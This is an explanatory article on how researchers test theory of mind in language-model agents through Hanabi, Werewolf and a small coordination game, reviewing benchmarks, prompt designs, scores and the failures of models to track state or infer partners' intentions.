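# Theory of mind in language-model agents, tested in Hanabi, Werewolf and similar games

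## Theory of mind and the rules of Hanabi and Werewolf

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend, and to act on it. The term comes from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability, and psychologists have since studied when children acquire it. Researchers now ask whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have it too. One way to find out is to have the models play games that are hard to win without some grasp of what the other players think. Researchers often use Hanabi, a cooperative card game with very little communication, and Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority lies to everyone else.

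To have a language model play such a game as an agent, researchers give it a prompt that describes the game, sometimes with notes or tools, and pass the moves it chooses to the game program. For such an agent, "theory of mind" refers to behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience.

### Orders of belief

Psychologists usually test for theory of mind with a false-belief story. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses one about a brother and sister, Murat and Ayla. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ayla moves it to the toy box. The child is then asked where Murat will look when he comes back. The correct answer is the drawer, because Murat does not know that the chocolate has moved. A child who gets this right has formed a first-order belief, which is a belief about what another person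 thinks or intends. Most three-year-olds answer "toy box", where the chocolate is. Children start to pass at around four.

In a harder version of the test, Murat walks past the window and sees Ayla moving the chocolate, and she does not notice him. Murat knows where the chocolate is, but Ayla thinks he doesn't. When asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look, the correct answer is again the drawer, but reaching it takes a second-order belief, a belief about what someone thinks about another person's beliefs. In games, the other person is often oneself, as in "she thinks that I think". Children need another one to three years before they pass this version. Reasoning through two or more such layers is called recursive belief modelling.

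The twisted story does not separate two errors that lead to the same wrong answer. A child who wrongly says "toy box" may be reporting where the chocolate is, without considering anyone's beliefs, or where Murat now believes it is, which is sound reasoning that stops one layer short. In a modified version, the mother finds the chocolate and moves it again, to the TV stand, while both children are out. A child who reports the real location then says "TV stand", while one who reports Murat's belief says "toy box". When Arslan and colleagues gave this version to 72 five- and six-year-olds, only 17% of the answers were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% gave Murat's belief and 29% the real location, so most of the children who failed were still reasoning about someone's beliefs. Tests of machines have the same problem, since a wrong answer is informative only if different errors lead to different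 answers.

### Answering, stating and acting

Most tests of theory of mind in language models have followed the format of the chocolate story, in which the model reads a text and answers a question about what a character believes. These tests are easy to run and mark, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports critics' objection that a model may have seen the test material in training or may answer from superficial patterns. The tests also involve an odd kind of social reasoning, because the model takes no part in the story and has nothing to decide.

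Stating what another player believes during a game is a different task, because the beliefs belong to other agents and change every turn. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has agents do this in Hanabi. Whenever an agent gives a clue, it writes down its reason and how it expects the receiver to interpret the clue, and the receiver writes down its actual interpretation. If the interpretation matches the reason, the receiver has a correct first-order belief. If the prediction matches the interpretation, the giver has a correct second-order belief. Having to write about a partner's view may prompt an agent to consider it when it otherwise would not have. In the Werewolf games of *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), agents answer questions about beliefs only after the game ends, so the questions cannot affect their play.

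An agent that can state a belief about another player may still fail to act well on it. Riemer and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the ability to predict what others will do "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them "functional" theory of mind. They illustrate the difference with a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who only ever plays rock. A person who has noticed this will predict rock and play paper. Tests designed for people rarely check the second step because we take it for granted in people. Riemer and colleagues describe simple cases in which prominent open-source models predict the other player well and still choose badly, a mismatch that *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses as the "knowing-doing gap".

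Riemer and colleagues point out that functional theory of mind requires an agent to adapt to others, but not necessarily to model their minds explicitly. Someone who has lost to rock five times in rock-paper-scissors may switch to paper by trial and error. A good move is therefore weak evidence that an agent reasoned about beliefs. Nor does a correct statement about beliefs strongly suggest that a good move will follow.

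### The rules of Hanabi

Hanabi, designed by Antoine Bauza, won the Spiel des Jahres, the German game-of-the-year award, in 2013. Two to five players form one team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours (red, green, blue, yellow and white), and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards, or four when four or five people play. Unusually, players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own.

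On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Give a clue.** The player names one colour or one number and points out every card in a teammate's hand that matches it. A clue costs one clue token. The team starts with eight, and players may say nothing else about the cards.
- **Discard a card.** This wins back one token, up to the limit of eight, and the player draws a replacement.
- **Play a card.** If the card is the next one its stack needs, it joins the stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. Either way the player draws a new card.

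Completing a stack also wins back a token. The game ends when the team finishes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when every player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Many researchers, including Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, instead count the cards played up to that point, which makes a reckless team look much better.

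Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 clues in a perfect game. The team has to play 25 of the 50 cards, and at least eight more will still be in the players' hands at the end, which leaves at most 17 discards. Each discard recovers one clue token, as does completing each of the first four stacks (the fifth ends the game), and the team starts with eight tokens. A player needs both the colour and the number to know a card fully, and 29 clues are too few to supply both for all 25 cards, so players have to infer more from a clue than its literal content.

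### A red clue, step by step

Suppose Ana and Ben are playing as a pair and the red 1 is on the table. Ana sees that Ben's only red card is the red 2. She spends a token, points to the card and says "red".

Taken literally, the clue means that this card is red and Ben's other cards are not. If he can see no other red cards in Ana's hand or the discard pile, nine remain unaccounted for: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 would be playable, so judging by colour alone, he has a two in nine chance, or about 22%, of holding one. Playing the card would usually lose a life.

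So Ben asks himself why Ana gave the clue. She can see the card, she wants the same score as he does, and she has just used a scarce clue token. If the card were a red 4, hearing its colour now would hardly help him, and she could have kept the token. If it were the red 5, which has only one copy, she might want to stop him from discarding it, but she would more naturally have said "five". If it is the red 2, the clue makes sense. Ben concludes that Ana means him to play the card, and he does. The clue gave only the colour, so he inferred that the card is a 2 from a first-order belief about her intention.

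Before giving the clue, Ana had to predict that Ben would see the red 1, wonder why she had given the clue, and conclude that he should play his card. Her prediction is a second-order belief because it concerns what Ben would think she intended. If Ben takes clues only at face value, he will keep the card and the token will have been mostly wasted. Ana can also use this kind of prediction to decide when not to give a clue. If Ben's one red card had been the 4, the clue "red" would still have been true, but it could have led him to play the card and lose a life.

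Players also draw inferences from the clues a partner did not give. In an example from Bard and colleagues, a player who is told that one card is red infers that it must be playable, partly because the clue-giver passed up a useful clue to someone else. The player may also ask why the partner gave a colour when a number would have been more direct, and infer that another card in the same hand must have the same number and be unplayable.

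Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. In a three-player example, Ana, Ben and Cleo take turns in that order. No red card is on the table yet, and a white 2 would be playable. Ana tells Cleo that one of her cards is a 2. Cleo will assume it is the white 2, but it is the red 2, and playing it now would be a mistake. Ben can see Cleo's card and expects her to make that mistake. The only sensible explanation for Ana's hint is that Ben holds the red 1 in a predictable place, such as his most recently drawn card, and that Ana expects him to play it before Cleo's turn. He does, Cleo safely plays her red 2, and a single hint token has got two cards played. For this to work, Ben has to reason about Ana's plan for Cleo's false belief.

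Partners who play together regularly can skip much of this by agreeing, for example, that a newly marked card is playable. Such an agreement is a convention, a shared understanding of what a move means beyond its literal content. A player who follows it can make the right move without thinking about the partner.

### Why Hanabi became a test

Bard and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google Brain, proposed Hanabi as a challenge for artificial intelligence in 2019. By then, computers had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and two-player poker. In those games one side's gain is the other side's loss, and a program can look for a strategy that guarantees a certain result whoever the opponent is. Hanabi has no such strategy, because how well a strategy works depends on how the teammates play. A team can also get stuck in habits that no single member can improve on alone. In the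 extreme case, nobody sends or heeds signals, and a player who started doing either alone would gain nothing.

Bard and colleagues argue that Hanabi calls for theory of mind, mainly because of how people play it. In their first game, beginners start pointing out playable cards because they realise that the owner cannot see them. They also confidently play cards they know only in part, assuming that the clue had a purpose. Written guides for advanced players justify their conventions by what one player will think another meant. This evidence is suggestive, but Bard and colleagues grant that the role of theory of mind is hard to quantify. The evidence also concerns how people learn the game, which leaves open whether a machine has to learn it the same way.

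HatBot, one of the programs in the comparison, plays Hanabi well without reasoning about what other players intend. Teams of five HatBots average over 22 points out of 25. The program treats a clue as a number. It works out a recommended action for each of the other players, adds up the codes for those actions, takes the remainder after a division, and gives the clue that stands for the result. Each teammate sees every hand but their own, so they can work out the recommendations for the others and subtract those codes to find their own. A high Hanabi score therefore proves that a team shares a code. Whether the code involves reasoning about minds is a separate question, and much depends on who is playing.

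In self-play, copies of the same model or program fill every seat. Because they have the same habits, they may communicate in a code that other players would not understand.

In cross-play, separately developed agents play on the same team. A private code is useless there, so an agent has to infer its partners' intentions from their moves unless it happens to share their conventions.

Bard and colleagues proposed both as challenges. They called the harder one "ad-hoc" team play and suggested that the agent watch ten of its future teammates' games before joining them.

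### The rules of Werewolf

Werewolf is a version of Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student in Moscow, invented in the 1980s. It is a social deduction game with hidden roles, in which an informed minority deceives an uninformed majority. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its many variants, which language models play against each other on Kaggle's Game Arena platform. Eight players receive their roles in secret: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. The werewolves know who each other are, while everyone else knows only their own role.

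The game alternates between night and day. At night the doctor picks a player to protect, the seer picks a player and learns that player's role, and the wolves agree on a victim, who dies unless the doctor protected that player. In the morning a moderator announces any death and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors then debate in turn, for at most two rounds, and vote on whom to exile. The exiled player's role also becomes public. The village side, which includes the seer and the doctor, wins by exiling both wolves. The wolf side wins once there are as many wolves as remaining villagers.

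Small changes to these rules affect how much deception matters. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first tried a standard version, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview in all eight seats for 500 games, and the village won 73.4% of them. In this version the village has a simple strategy: the seer announces the role at once, the doctor protects the seer every night, and the wolves can do little while the seer checks one player after another. Under the platform's final rules, the doctor cannot protect himself, or protect the same player two nights running. A tied vote now removes nobody, and the order of speaking and voting rotates. With these changes, the village's share of wins fell to 56.7%. Results from the standard version would have reflected this strategy as much as skill at detecting lies.

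### A wolf's lie, step by step

Dora is a wolf. On the first day she says, "I am the seer. I checked Emil last night, and he is a wolf." She knows this is false because she knows who the other wolf is.

A villager who hears this has to work out why Dora said it, as Ben did with Ana's red clue. Ben could assume that Ana wanted to help him, but the villager has to weigh two explanations. Dora may be the seer reporting what she found, or a wolf who wants the village to exile a villager. The explanation he settles on is a first-order belief about Dora. Dora has to predict which one he will choose. She is trying to control what the villagers believe about what she knows, which takes a second-order belief, as Ana's clue did.

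Simpler lies need less recursive reasoning. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, a study of children, cites the finding that they begin to lay false tracks at around age four when hiding a toy. The child needs only a first-order belief, "she will believe it is under that cup", because the seeker, unlike the other players in Dora's game of Werewolf, has no reason to suspect a trick.

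Dora also has to consider each listener separately. The real seer will know she is lying, because the game has only one seer, and may say so. The village would then have to choose between two self-declared seers. If the village exiles Emil, the moderator will reveal that he was not a wolf and Dora's claim will collapse, so the lie gets her one exile but probably exposes her right after the vote. A wolf who thinks a day ahead might do better to say that she checked Emil and found him innocent. He is innocent, so the claim carries little risk and earns her some trust.

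*Beyond Survival* (2025) describes a game between language models in which a wolf's lie succeeded when it should have failed. Some versions of Werewolf include a witch, who can save the wolves' victim. In this game, the witch had saved a villager, and a wolf then claimed to have been that night's target. The witch believed the claim, despite being the village-side player best placed to know it was false. This is an anecdote about 2025 models, but it shows how a lie can succeed without any skill on the liar's part when a listener doesn't check it against information it already has.

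### What the two games ask of a player

In Hanabi, Ana and Ben both gain when Ben interprets the clue as she meant it, and neither has any reason to mislead the other. Liang and colleagues chose Hanabi over Werewolf and poker for this reason, since it lets them study how agents infer a partner's intentions without the complication of deception. In Werewolf, a wolf gains by misleading the villagers, and they gain by noticing the attempt. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that a model has to be able both to manipulate and to detect manipulation, because the platform assigns roles at random.

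Both games involve recursive reasoning, but the skills they require overlap less than this suggests. Ben's inference works only because he assumes that Ana is trying to help. An agent that makes the same assumption in Werewolf will believe Dora, and one that is as suspicious in Hanabi as a Werewolf villager will not play its red 2.

On the village side, the seer is in the most awkward position, because it has to convince the villagers of something true and important while the wolves listen to the same debate. A seer who convinces everybody is the obvious victim for the coming night. Under Game Arena's rules, the doctor can protect the seer that night but not the next. The seer therefore has to judge when being believed is worth the danger, which involves predicting how both the villagers and the wolves will react to the same words.

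The games also differ in how much an observer can learn from a move. In Hanabi, an observer can check the cards to see whether Ben interpreted the clue correctly. A vote in Werewolf is much harder to interpret. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that capable models tend to settle on a common target during the debate, so the final vote mostly reflects conformity with the group, and a model that has correctly identified a wolf may still vote for somebody else to keep its cover.

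## Scoring Hanabi teams made of one model

The simplest way to test a language model at Hanabi is self-play, in which copies of the model play a number of games as a team and researchers report their average score. Each copy works separately and sees only what its own player may see.

A game program holds the deck and enforces the rules. On each turn it describes the position in text and gives a numbered list of legal moves. The description covers the remaining lives and clue tokens, the stacks, the discard pile, the teammates' cards and what the player has learned about its own cards. The model replies with a number, usually after some reasoning, and the program carries out the move and prompts the next copy of the model. Most games last 60 turns or more, so a team can play sensibly for most of a game and still ruin its score with a few bad answers.

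### Choices that change the score

Researchers can score a team that loses all three lives as zero, as in the published rules, or let it keep its points. The choice matters less when the team fails early, because it has fewer points to lose. Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini, a small model from xAI, play the same five-player deal ten times with a minimal prompt. The average score was 12.2, including one game in which the team lost its last life with 3 points. Without that game, the average would have been 13.2. Scoring it as zero would have lowered the average from 12.2 to 11.9.

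Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to play aggressively until it had lost two lives and cautiously after that, and it sometimes lost the third before the deck ran out. If a Gemini team has 16 points when it loses its third life, it scores 0 under the published rule and 16 under the other. Grok-3-mini rarely lost lives, so switching to the published rule would probably improve its score relative to Gemini's.

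Scores also depend on the deal, since a deck with most of its 1s near the bottom is hard for any team. Ramesh and colleagues therefore fixed ten shuffles in advance and gave every model the same ones. This makes the comparison fairer, but ten games is still a small sample, as the effect of that single 3-point game shows. The shuffles may also be less useful for testing later models, whose training data could include the complete games that the researchers have published. To avoid this problem, the researchers used other deals when they tested a model they had trained on some of those games.

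The stronger language models usually score somewhat lower as the team grows. In a pair, each player learns about her cards only from her partner. In a larger team, if one player says "twos" and the next says "green", a third can combine the clues to find the green 2 in her hand. But she also has more hands to watch and fewer turns of her own.

### Specialised programs and the first language models

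Before anyone tested chatbots at Hanabi, researchers had trained specialised programs to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts its behaviour according to the score. Three such methods, published between 2019 and 2021, reached about 24 points out of 25 in two-player self-play, but generally needed tens of millions of games to do so. Their scores fell substantially in larger teams and with unfamiliar partners.

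These results show that near-perfect teamwork is possible under Hanabi's rules. They are a poor benchmark for theory of mind, though, because a program that scores this well may rely on a private code, as HatBot does. If a language model scores 16 and such a program scores 24, the model may be worse at inferring intentions, or it may only lack a code.

The first language models to play Hanabi were weak. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, played poorly after light training on a small set of Hanabi data. The older and much smaller BERT and DistilBERT did better after fuller training. Each averaged about 10 points over 1,200 games, with a best game of 23. Larger versions of BERT scored no higher.

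Other researchers changed the prompt rather than the model. According to Ramesh and colleagues, Agashe and colleagues' LLM-Coordination project added a step in which the model reasons about its partner, then had it think through its move and check the answer before playing. The check was meant to reduce fatal mistakes, which can hide the model's understanding of its partner by ending the game before that understanding can improve the score.

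### Six points or fourteen

Scores had risen by 2025, after reasoning models appeared, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of planning and social games, tested nine models at Hanabi. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did best, with 16.4 points in pairs and 14.2 in teams of five. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, never averaged more than 6.6.

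DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, averaged 6.0 points with two players, 16.0 with three, 11.3 with four and 13.0 with five. Nothing in the rules explains the ten-point gain from adding a third player, and most of the other models scored about the same with two players as with three. Yao and colleagues called R1's performance erratic and took it as a sign of insufficient strategic reasoning. Ramesh and colleagues then tested R1 in two-player games with a simple prompt, and it scored 14.2.

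The prompt is unlikely to be the cause. Yao and colleagues gave their models more help than Ramesh and colleagues gave R1, and in a direct comparison using Grok-3-mini, the fuller prompt produced the higher score.

A small number of games is a more likely explanation. Yao and colleagues do not report how many they ran, which is one of Ramesh and colleagues' main complaints about the benchmark. Every Hanabi score for the other eight models is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if each team size had played five games. R1's 11.3 is not, and it would take at least three games to produce that average. If R1 did play only three games in pairs, its average of 6.0 means 18 points in total, which could come from one decent game and two that ended early.

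Formatting may also have affected the scores. Ramesh and colleagues found that DeepSeek's models sometimes replied in the wrong format, which could halt a game. They recommend asking again until the model gives a valid answer, or resuming the game from the same position. SPIN-Bench's general rules allow a model ten retries after an illegal move and then count the game as lost. A model could lose points this way even if it understood the position. It is also not entirely clear how Yao and colleagues scored teams that ran out of lives. They used "the final score when the game ends", which Ramesh and colleagues took to mean that such teams keep their points.

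The two results for R1 differ by 8.2 points, which is more than the typical gap between reasoning models and other models within a single study. Hanabi scores from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless the benchmarks use the same deals and prompt and treat failed games the same way.

### Three prompts

In the largest test so far, Ramesh and colleagues compared 17 models in teams of two to five players. Each model played ten deals at each team size, for a total of 40 games per prompt. The researchers gave the two main prompts to all 17 models and a third prompt to four of the best. They named the prompts after Sherlock Holmes characters.

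Watson, the minimal prompt, describes the position and lists a few priorities, such as playing a card known to be safe. Sherlock adds deductions that the game program makes from past clues. If Ana says "red" and points to one of Ben's five cards, Ben's Watson prompt records that this card is red, while his Sherlock prompt also records that the other four are not. Sherlock also gives detailed strategy advice and instructs the model to work out the probability of each card before it moves.

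In Mycroft, the agent is no longer given the deductions and has to keep track of its own. On every turn it writes down what it and each teammate know about their cards, and on its next turn it gets these notes back, along with the previous position and its earlier reasoning. Ramesh and colleagues would have preferred to supply the agent's whole history, but after about 30 turns it no longer fit in the models' context windows.

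| What the prompt contains | Watson | Sherlock | Mycroft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues about the player's own cards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clues teammates have received about theirs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which colours and numbers past clues rule out | No | Yes | No |
| Strategy advice | Brief | Detailed | Detailed |
| Teammates' latest moves | No | No | Yes |
| The agent's notes from its last turn | No | No | Yes |

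Even the minimal prompt lists what teammates have been told about their own cards, so under Watson and Sherlock a player does not have to work out what its partner knows. Ramesh and colleagues added the list after finding that models otherwise repeated clues their teammates already had.

However, the sample prompts for Watson and Sherlock contain no record of past moves. Ben can see that one of his cards is red, but not that Ana just told him so, or what else she could have done with her turn. He needs that evidence to work out why she gave the clue. He can still guess that somebody had a reason for mentioning the card. But Sherlock was meant to show the models at their best, and it leaves out much of the information a human player would use.

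### What the 17 models scored

Even with the minimal prompt, reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points, while the others averaged fewer than 10. OpenAI's o3 scored highest under Watson in teams of two, three and four. In teams of five, it scored 0.9 points lower than DeepSeek R1.

Under Sherlock, the best reasoning models averaged between 15 and 18 points. Grok-3-mini scored highest in teams of three (18.0) and four (17.4), and was within half a point of the top score at the other two team sizes. Strong human players and the specialised programs score higher. Even R3D2, which was built to handle any team size rather than to excel at one, scores at least 20 with up to four players and about 18 with five.

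The extra help in Sherlock raised some models' scores and lowered others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini gained 2.7 points on average, while o4-mini, a smaller model related to o3, gained 0.6 and did no better in the larger teams. Every model without reasoning training got worse except Mistral Medium 3. The GPT-4.1 family lost 2.4 points on average, Grok-3 lost 3.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1.

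It seems odd that correct information and sound advice would lower a player's score by four points. Most of these models also played noticeably shorter games under Sherlock, which suggests they lost their lives sooner. Ramesh and colleagues think the models had trouble weighing several instructions at once. In one example, a model holds a card already identified as the yellow 5 while the yellow stack is at 2. It writes that the next card should be a 3, then plays the 5 anyway on the grounds that this "might be safe". The move loses a life and the only yellow 5 in the deck. They suspect that the advice to protect valuable cards such as 5s distracted the model from the rule about playing cards in order.

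Another model played a green 5 on a green 2 because it expected to gain three points. Neither mistake was a failure to reason about other players' minds. A low Hanabi score may only mean that a model cannot apply the rules reliably, and this probably explains most of the low scores of the weakest models in the study. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Medium 3 typically lasted only 20 to 25 turns.

To find out which part of the help was useful, Ramesh and colleagues tested Grok-3-mini on the single five-player deal again, running each version of the prompt ten times. The model scored 14.5 with the SPIN-Bench prompt, which includes the deductions, and 15.4 with the deductions removed. It scored 16.1 with the full Sherlock prompt, which includes the deductions and an instruction to calculate with them.

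Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the model did not use the deductions well until it was prompted to. That may be right, but the evidence is weak because the rise from 14.5 to 15.4 comes from one model and one deal, and a single bad game in the same experiment moved an average by a full point. It is safer to conclude only that giving a model the correct deductions does not guarantee better play.

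### Losing track of the cards

Four reasoning models also played under Mycroft, where they had to keep their own notes. All four scored lower than under Sherlock. Averaged over team sizes, the drop was about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and 3.7 each for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An example from a five-player game shows how o4-mini's notes went wrong. On turn 10 it held four cards. Teammates had given it the clues "yellow" and "two", and both pointed only to the fourth card, so that card was the yellow 2 and the other three were neither yellow nor 2s. The model wrote this down correctly, played the yellow 2 and drew a new card.

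Before its next turn, a teammate said "red" and pointed to its second and third cards. Its notes should now have combined the new clue with the old ones:

| Card | What the clues allow | What o4-mini wrote |
|---|---|---|
| First | Green, white or blue; 1, 3, 4 or 5 | Yellow, green, white or blue; any number |
| Second | Red; 1, 3, 4 or 5 | Red; any number |
| Third | Red; 1, 3, 4 or 5 | Red; any number |
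| Fourth (new) | Yellow, green, white or blue; any number | Yellow, green, white or blue; any number |

The model applied the red clue correctly but dropped everything it had worked out before. It again treated yellow as possible for the first card and 2 as possible for all three old cards, even though the prompt included its previous notes, which had the right answer. It then decided to discard and threw away the first card, reasoning that the first and fourth were "equally unknown". From the clues alone, the first card could have been any of 12 different cards and the fourth any of 20. The discard may have done no harm, but the model's earlier notes contradicted its reason for choosing it.

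Its notes about other players lost information in the same way. On turn 10 it recorded that two cards in a teammate's hand could not be 1s, but five turns later it listed 1 as a possibility for both.

To see how common such errors were, Ramesh and colleagues gave a language model the correct deductions and had it grade the notes from five games on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok-3-mini averaged 0.46 and o4-mini 0.25. Grok-3-mini also scored higher in the games under Mycroft, averaging 14.9 to o4-mini's 11.3. The grades should be treated with some caution because o4-mini was also the grader. The game program already had the right answers, so the researchers could have counted the errors exactly, which would have been more convincing.

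### Memory or theory of mind?

The drop from Sherlock to Mycroft looks mainly like a failure of state tracking, which means keeping an accurate record of what has happened and what each player knows. The two prompts contain nearly the same strategy advice and differ mainly in who keeps the record. A short program can keep it perfectly, without any insight into players' motives. In the example, o4-mini had its old notes in front of it but failed to carry them forward, so "memory" is a slightly misleading word for what went wrong.

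State tracking and theory of mind are hard to separate completely. Ana cannot predict how Ben will interpret the clue "red" unless she remembers what he already knows about his hand. If her record is wrong, her prediction will be wrong, however well she reasons about him. An agent may therefore seem to lack theory of mind when its actual problem is state tracking.

The same example also contains an error that better notes would not have fixed. When o4-mini received the red clue, the red stack was empty, so the only playable red card was a 1. Given the cards the model could see and the fact that neither of its two red cards was a 2, those two could be any of six remaining red cards, three of which were 1s. Each had a 50% chance of being a 1, and there was an 80% chance that at least one was. A teammate who could see both cards had also just used a clue token to point them out.

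A human player would suspect that the teammate wanted a red 1 played. The model wrote only that the cards "might be R1", treated that as a reason not to discard them, and gave playing either one the lowest possible rating. The published example does not include the two cards' numbers, so the clue may have had another purpose, and the model would still have had to choose between the two cards. Still, the clue was fresh and the model had recorded it correctly, but it did not work out why the teammate had given it, which is the step Ben takes when he asks himself what Ana meant.

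One example cannot show how often this happens, but two further experiments give indirect evidence. In the first, Grok-3-mini proposed five moves on each turn and then picked the best. This added about 1.5 points under Watson for every team size except pairs, where it made no difference. Under Sherlock it added almost nothing, because the model kept proposing nearly the same move. Occasional slips should disappear when a model gets several attempts, so the errors that remained under Sherlock seem to be more persistent.

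In the second experiment, Ramesh and colleagues divided each decision among several copies of a model with different jobs. One copy read the history of the game and guessed what teammates had meant by their moves. Scores in two-player games varied widely, with one team scoring 23 and a few scoring below 10. The researchers blamed this copy's speculation and removed it from two-player games. Prompting a model to think about its partner's intentions evidently does not ensure that it gets them right, and a confident wrong guess can be worse than making no guess.

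Ramesh and colleagues take their results as initial evidence that language models, even with the program's deductions, lag behind people at tasks requiring theory of mind. The results fit that view but do not establish it, because the final score does not separate failures to read partners' intentions from other problems. A team that averages 16 may be taking foolish risks, wasting clue tokens or playing without the conventions that experienced human groups share. Sherlock also provides no information about past moves, which would hold back even a player who was good at reading intentions.

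### Newer models

The full paper appeared in 2026, but the 17 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since overtaken them. An earlier version, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, reported that the strongest of the 17 averaged more than 15 points.

Nobody appears to have published scores for the frontier models of late 2026 playing the full game move by move. The closest results come from two November 2026 studies, which mainly examine play with unfamiliar partners. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 playing directly, but in a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours, three numbers and one life. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol write programs that play the full game. The programs average about 19 to 20 points in self-play with three to five players.

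A model that writes such a program can work out its conventions in advance and leave the record-keeping to ordinary code, so it avoids the task that lowered o4-mini's score by nearly four points. The result shows that the newest models know how to play Hanabi well. Only direct play would show whether they could keep track of 60 turns and interpret a partner's clues as they arrive.

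## Pairing agents with unfamiliar partners

An agent that plays Hanabi only with copies of itself never meets a partner whose habits differ from its own. Researchers use cross-play to test zero-shot coordination, the harder task of cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practice or prior agreement. Two studies from November 2026, both by the same Oxford group, reached very different conclusions about how well language models do this.

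### How a strong team can fail with strangers

The problem is clearest in programs trained by reinforcement learning. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, by Shashank Reddy Chirra and colleagues, reports two-player Hanabi scores for a program trained only by playing itself. It averages 24.5 points out of 25 when paired with a copy of itself, but 15.6 when paired with programs from other training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions. With Will-Hanabi, a community-built bot that follows conventions popular among human players, it averages 4.0.

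During training, such a program might happen to treat the clue "yellow" as an instruction to discard the oldest card. Its copy learns to respond that way, the score rises, and training reinforces the convention. Another run might give the same clue a different meaning. Each convention works perfectly between copies from the same run, so self-play scores do not reveal that the conventions differ.

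Cross-play between runs catches this, but programs trained by the same method can score well together and still play poorly with other partners. A variant of the method keeps the program's moves more random during training, which stops it from settling on arbitrary codes. Its separate runs average 24.4 points together, almost as many as in self-play, but only 4.4 with Will-Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues therefore treat cross-play between runs as a necessary but not sufficient test.

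Language models usually have not trained together on a particular game, but copies of the same model still have much in common. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested seven models on a cooperative game in which isolated instances signal to each other in words. Across 300 word pairs, two different models consistently coordinated worse than two instances of the same model.

### The Cat and Dog game

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, by Adrian Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, mostly uses games much smaller than Hanabi, because a Hanabi score rarely shows why a team failed. The paper examines a game called Cat and Dog most closely.

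Alice and Bob are on opposite sides of a wall and share all points. Alice sees a cat or a dog on her side. She can give up 5 points to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal too. Or she can use a light bulb on Bob's side, turning it on or leaving it off without losing points. Bob then names the animal. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Either player can also end the game, which earns 1 point if Alice does it and 0.5 if Bob does.

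Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, because Bob can hardly get the answer wrong. The value of the light depends on whether Bob reads it as Alice meant it. If the chance of that is p and Bob makes a guess, the average result is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

This exceeds 5 only if p is greater than 0.75, so Alice should use the light only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob will understand it.

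With a stranger, she has no grounds for such confidence. "On" could mean cat or dog, and the two codes are equally good. If Bob is equally likely to use either, p is 0.5 and using the light earns nothing on average. When Bob sees only a light, guessing beats taking the 0.5 points only if p is above 0.525, so without a shared code he should take the 0.5 points.

Self-play rewards agents for using a code instead of removing the wall. Suppose many pairs train separately and each settles on one of the two codes at random. Every pair scores 10 in self-play, compared with 5 for a pair that removes the wall. When the agents change partners, about half of the new pairs share a code and score 10, while the rest lose 10, so the average is about zero. Agents that remove the wall still score 5 with any partner.

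To play well, Alice has to consider what Bob will think she means by the light, which requires a second-order belief. She should conclude that she cannot know.

### Two "natural" codes

In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code and that 5 guaranteed points were "very safe". It used the light anyway, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" should mean cat. GPT-5.2 decided that the "natural convention" was for "on" to mean dog, because turning on a light is like giving a warning. It did not consider taking the 0.5 points.

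Gemini 3 Pro uses the same code every time, so it does well with copies of itself. Some of the other models had no code. Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same position 100 times and found that Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral-14B turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. This may be because a model sees only one animal per game and takes the light to announce whatever is there, without considering what it would have done with the other animal.

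GPT-5.2 did better, removing the wall about 75% of the time. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did better still, though both are weaker than GPT-5.2 at mathematics and coding. They nearly always removed the wall as Alice, and as Bob they took the 0.5 points when they saw an unexplained signal.

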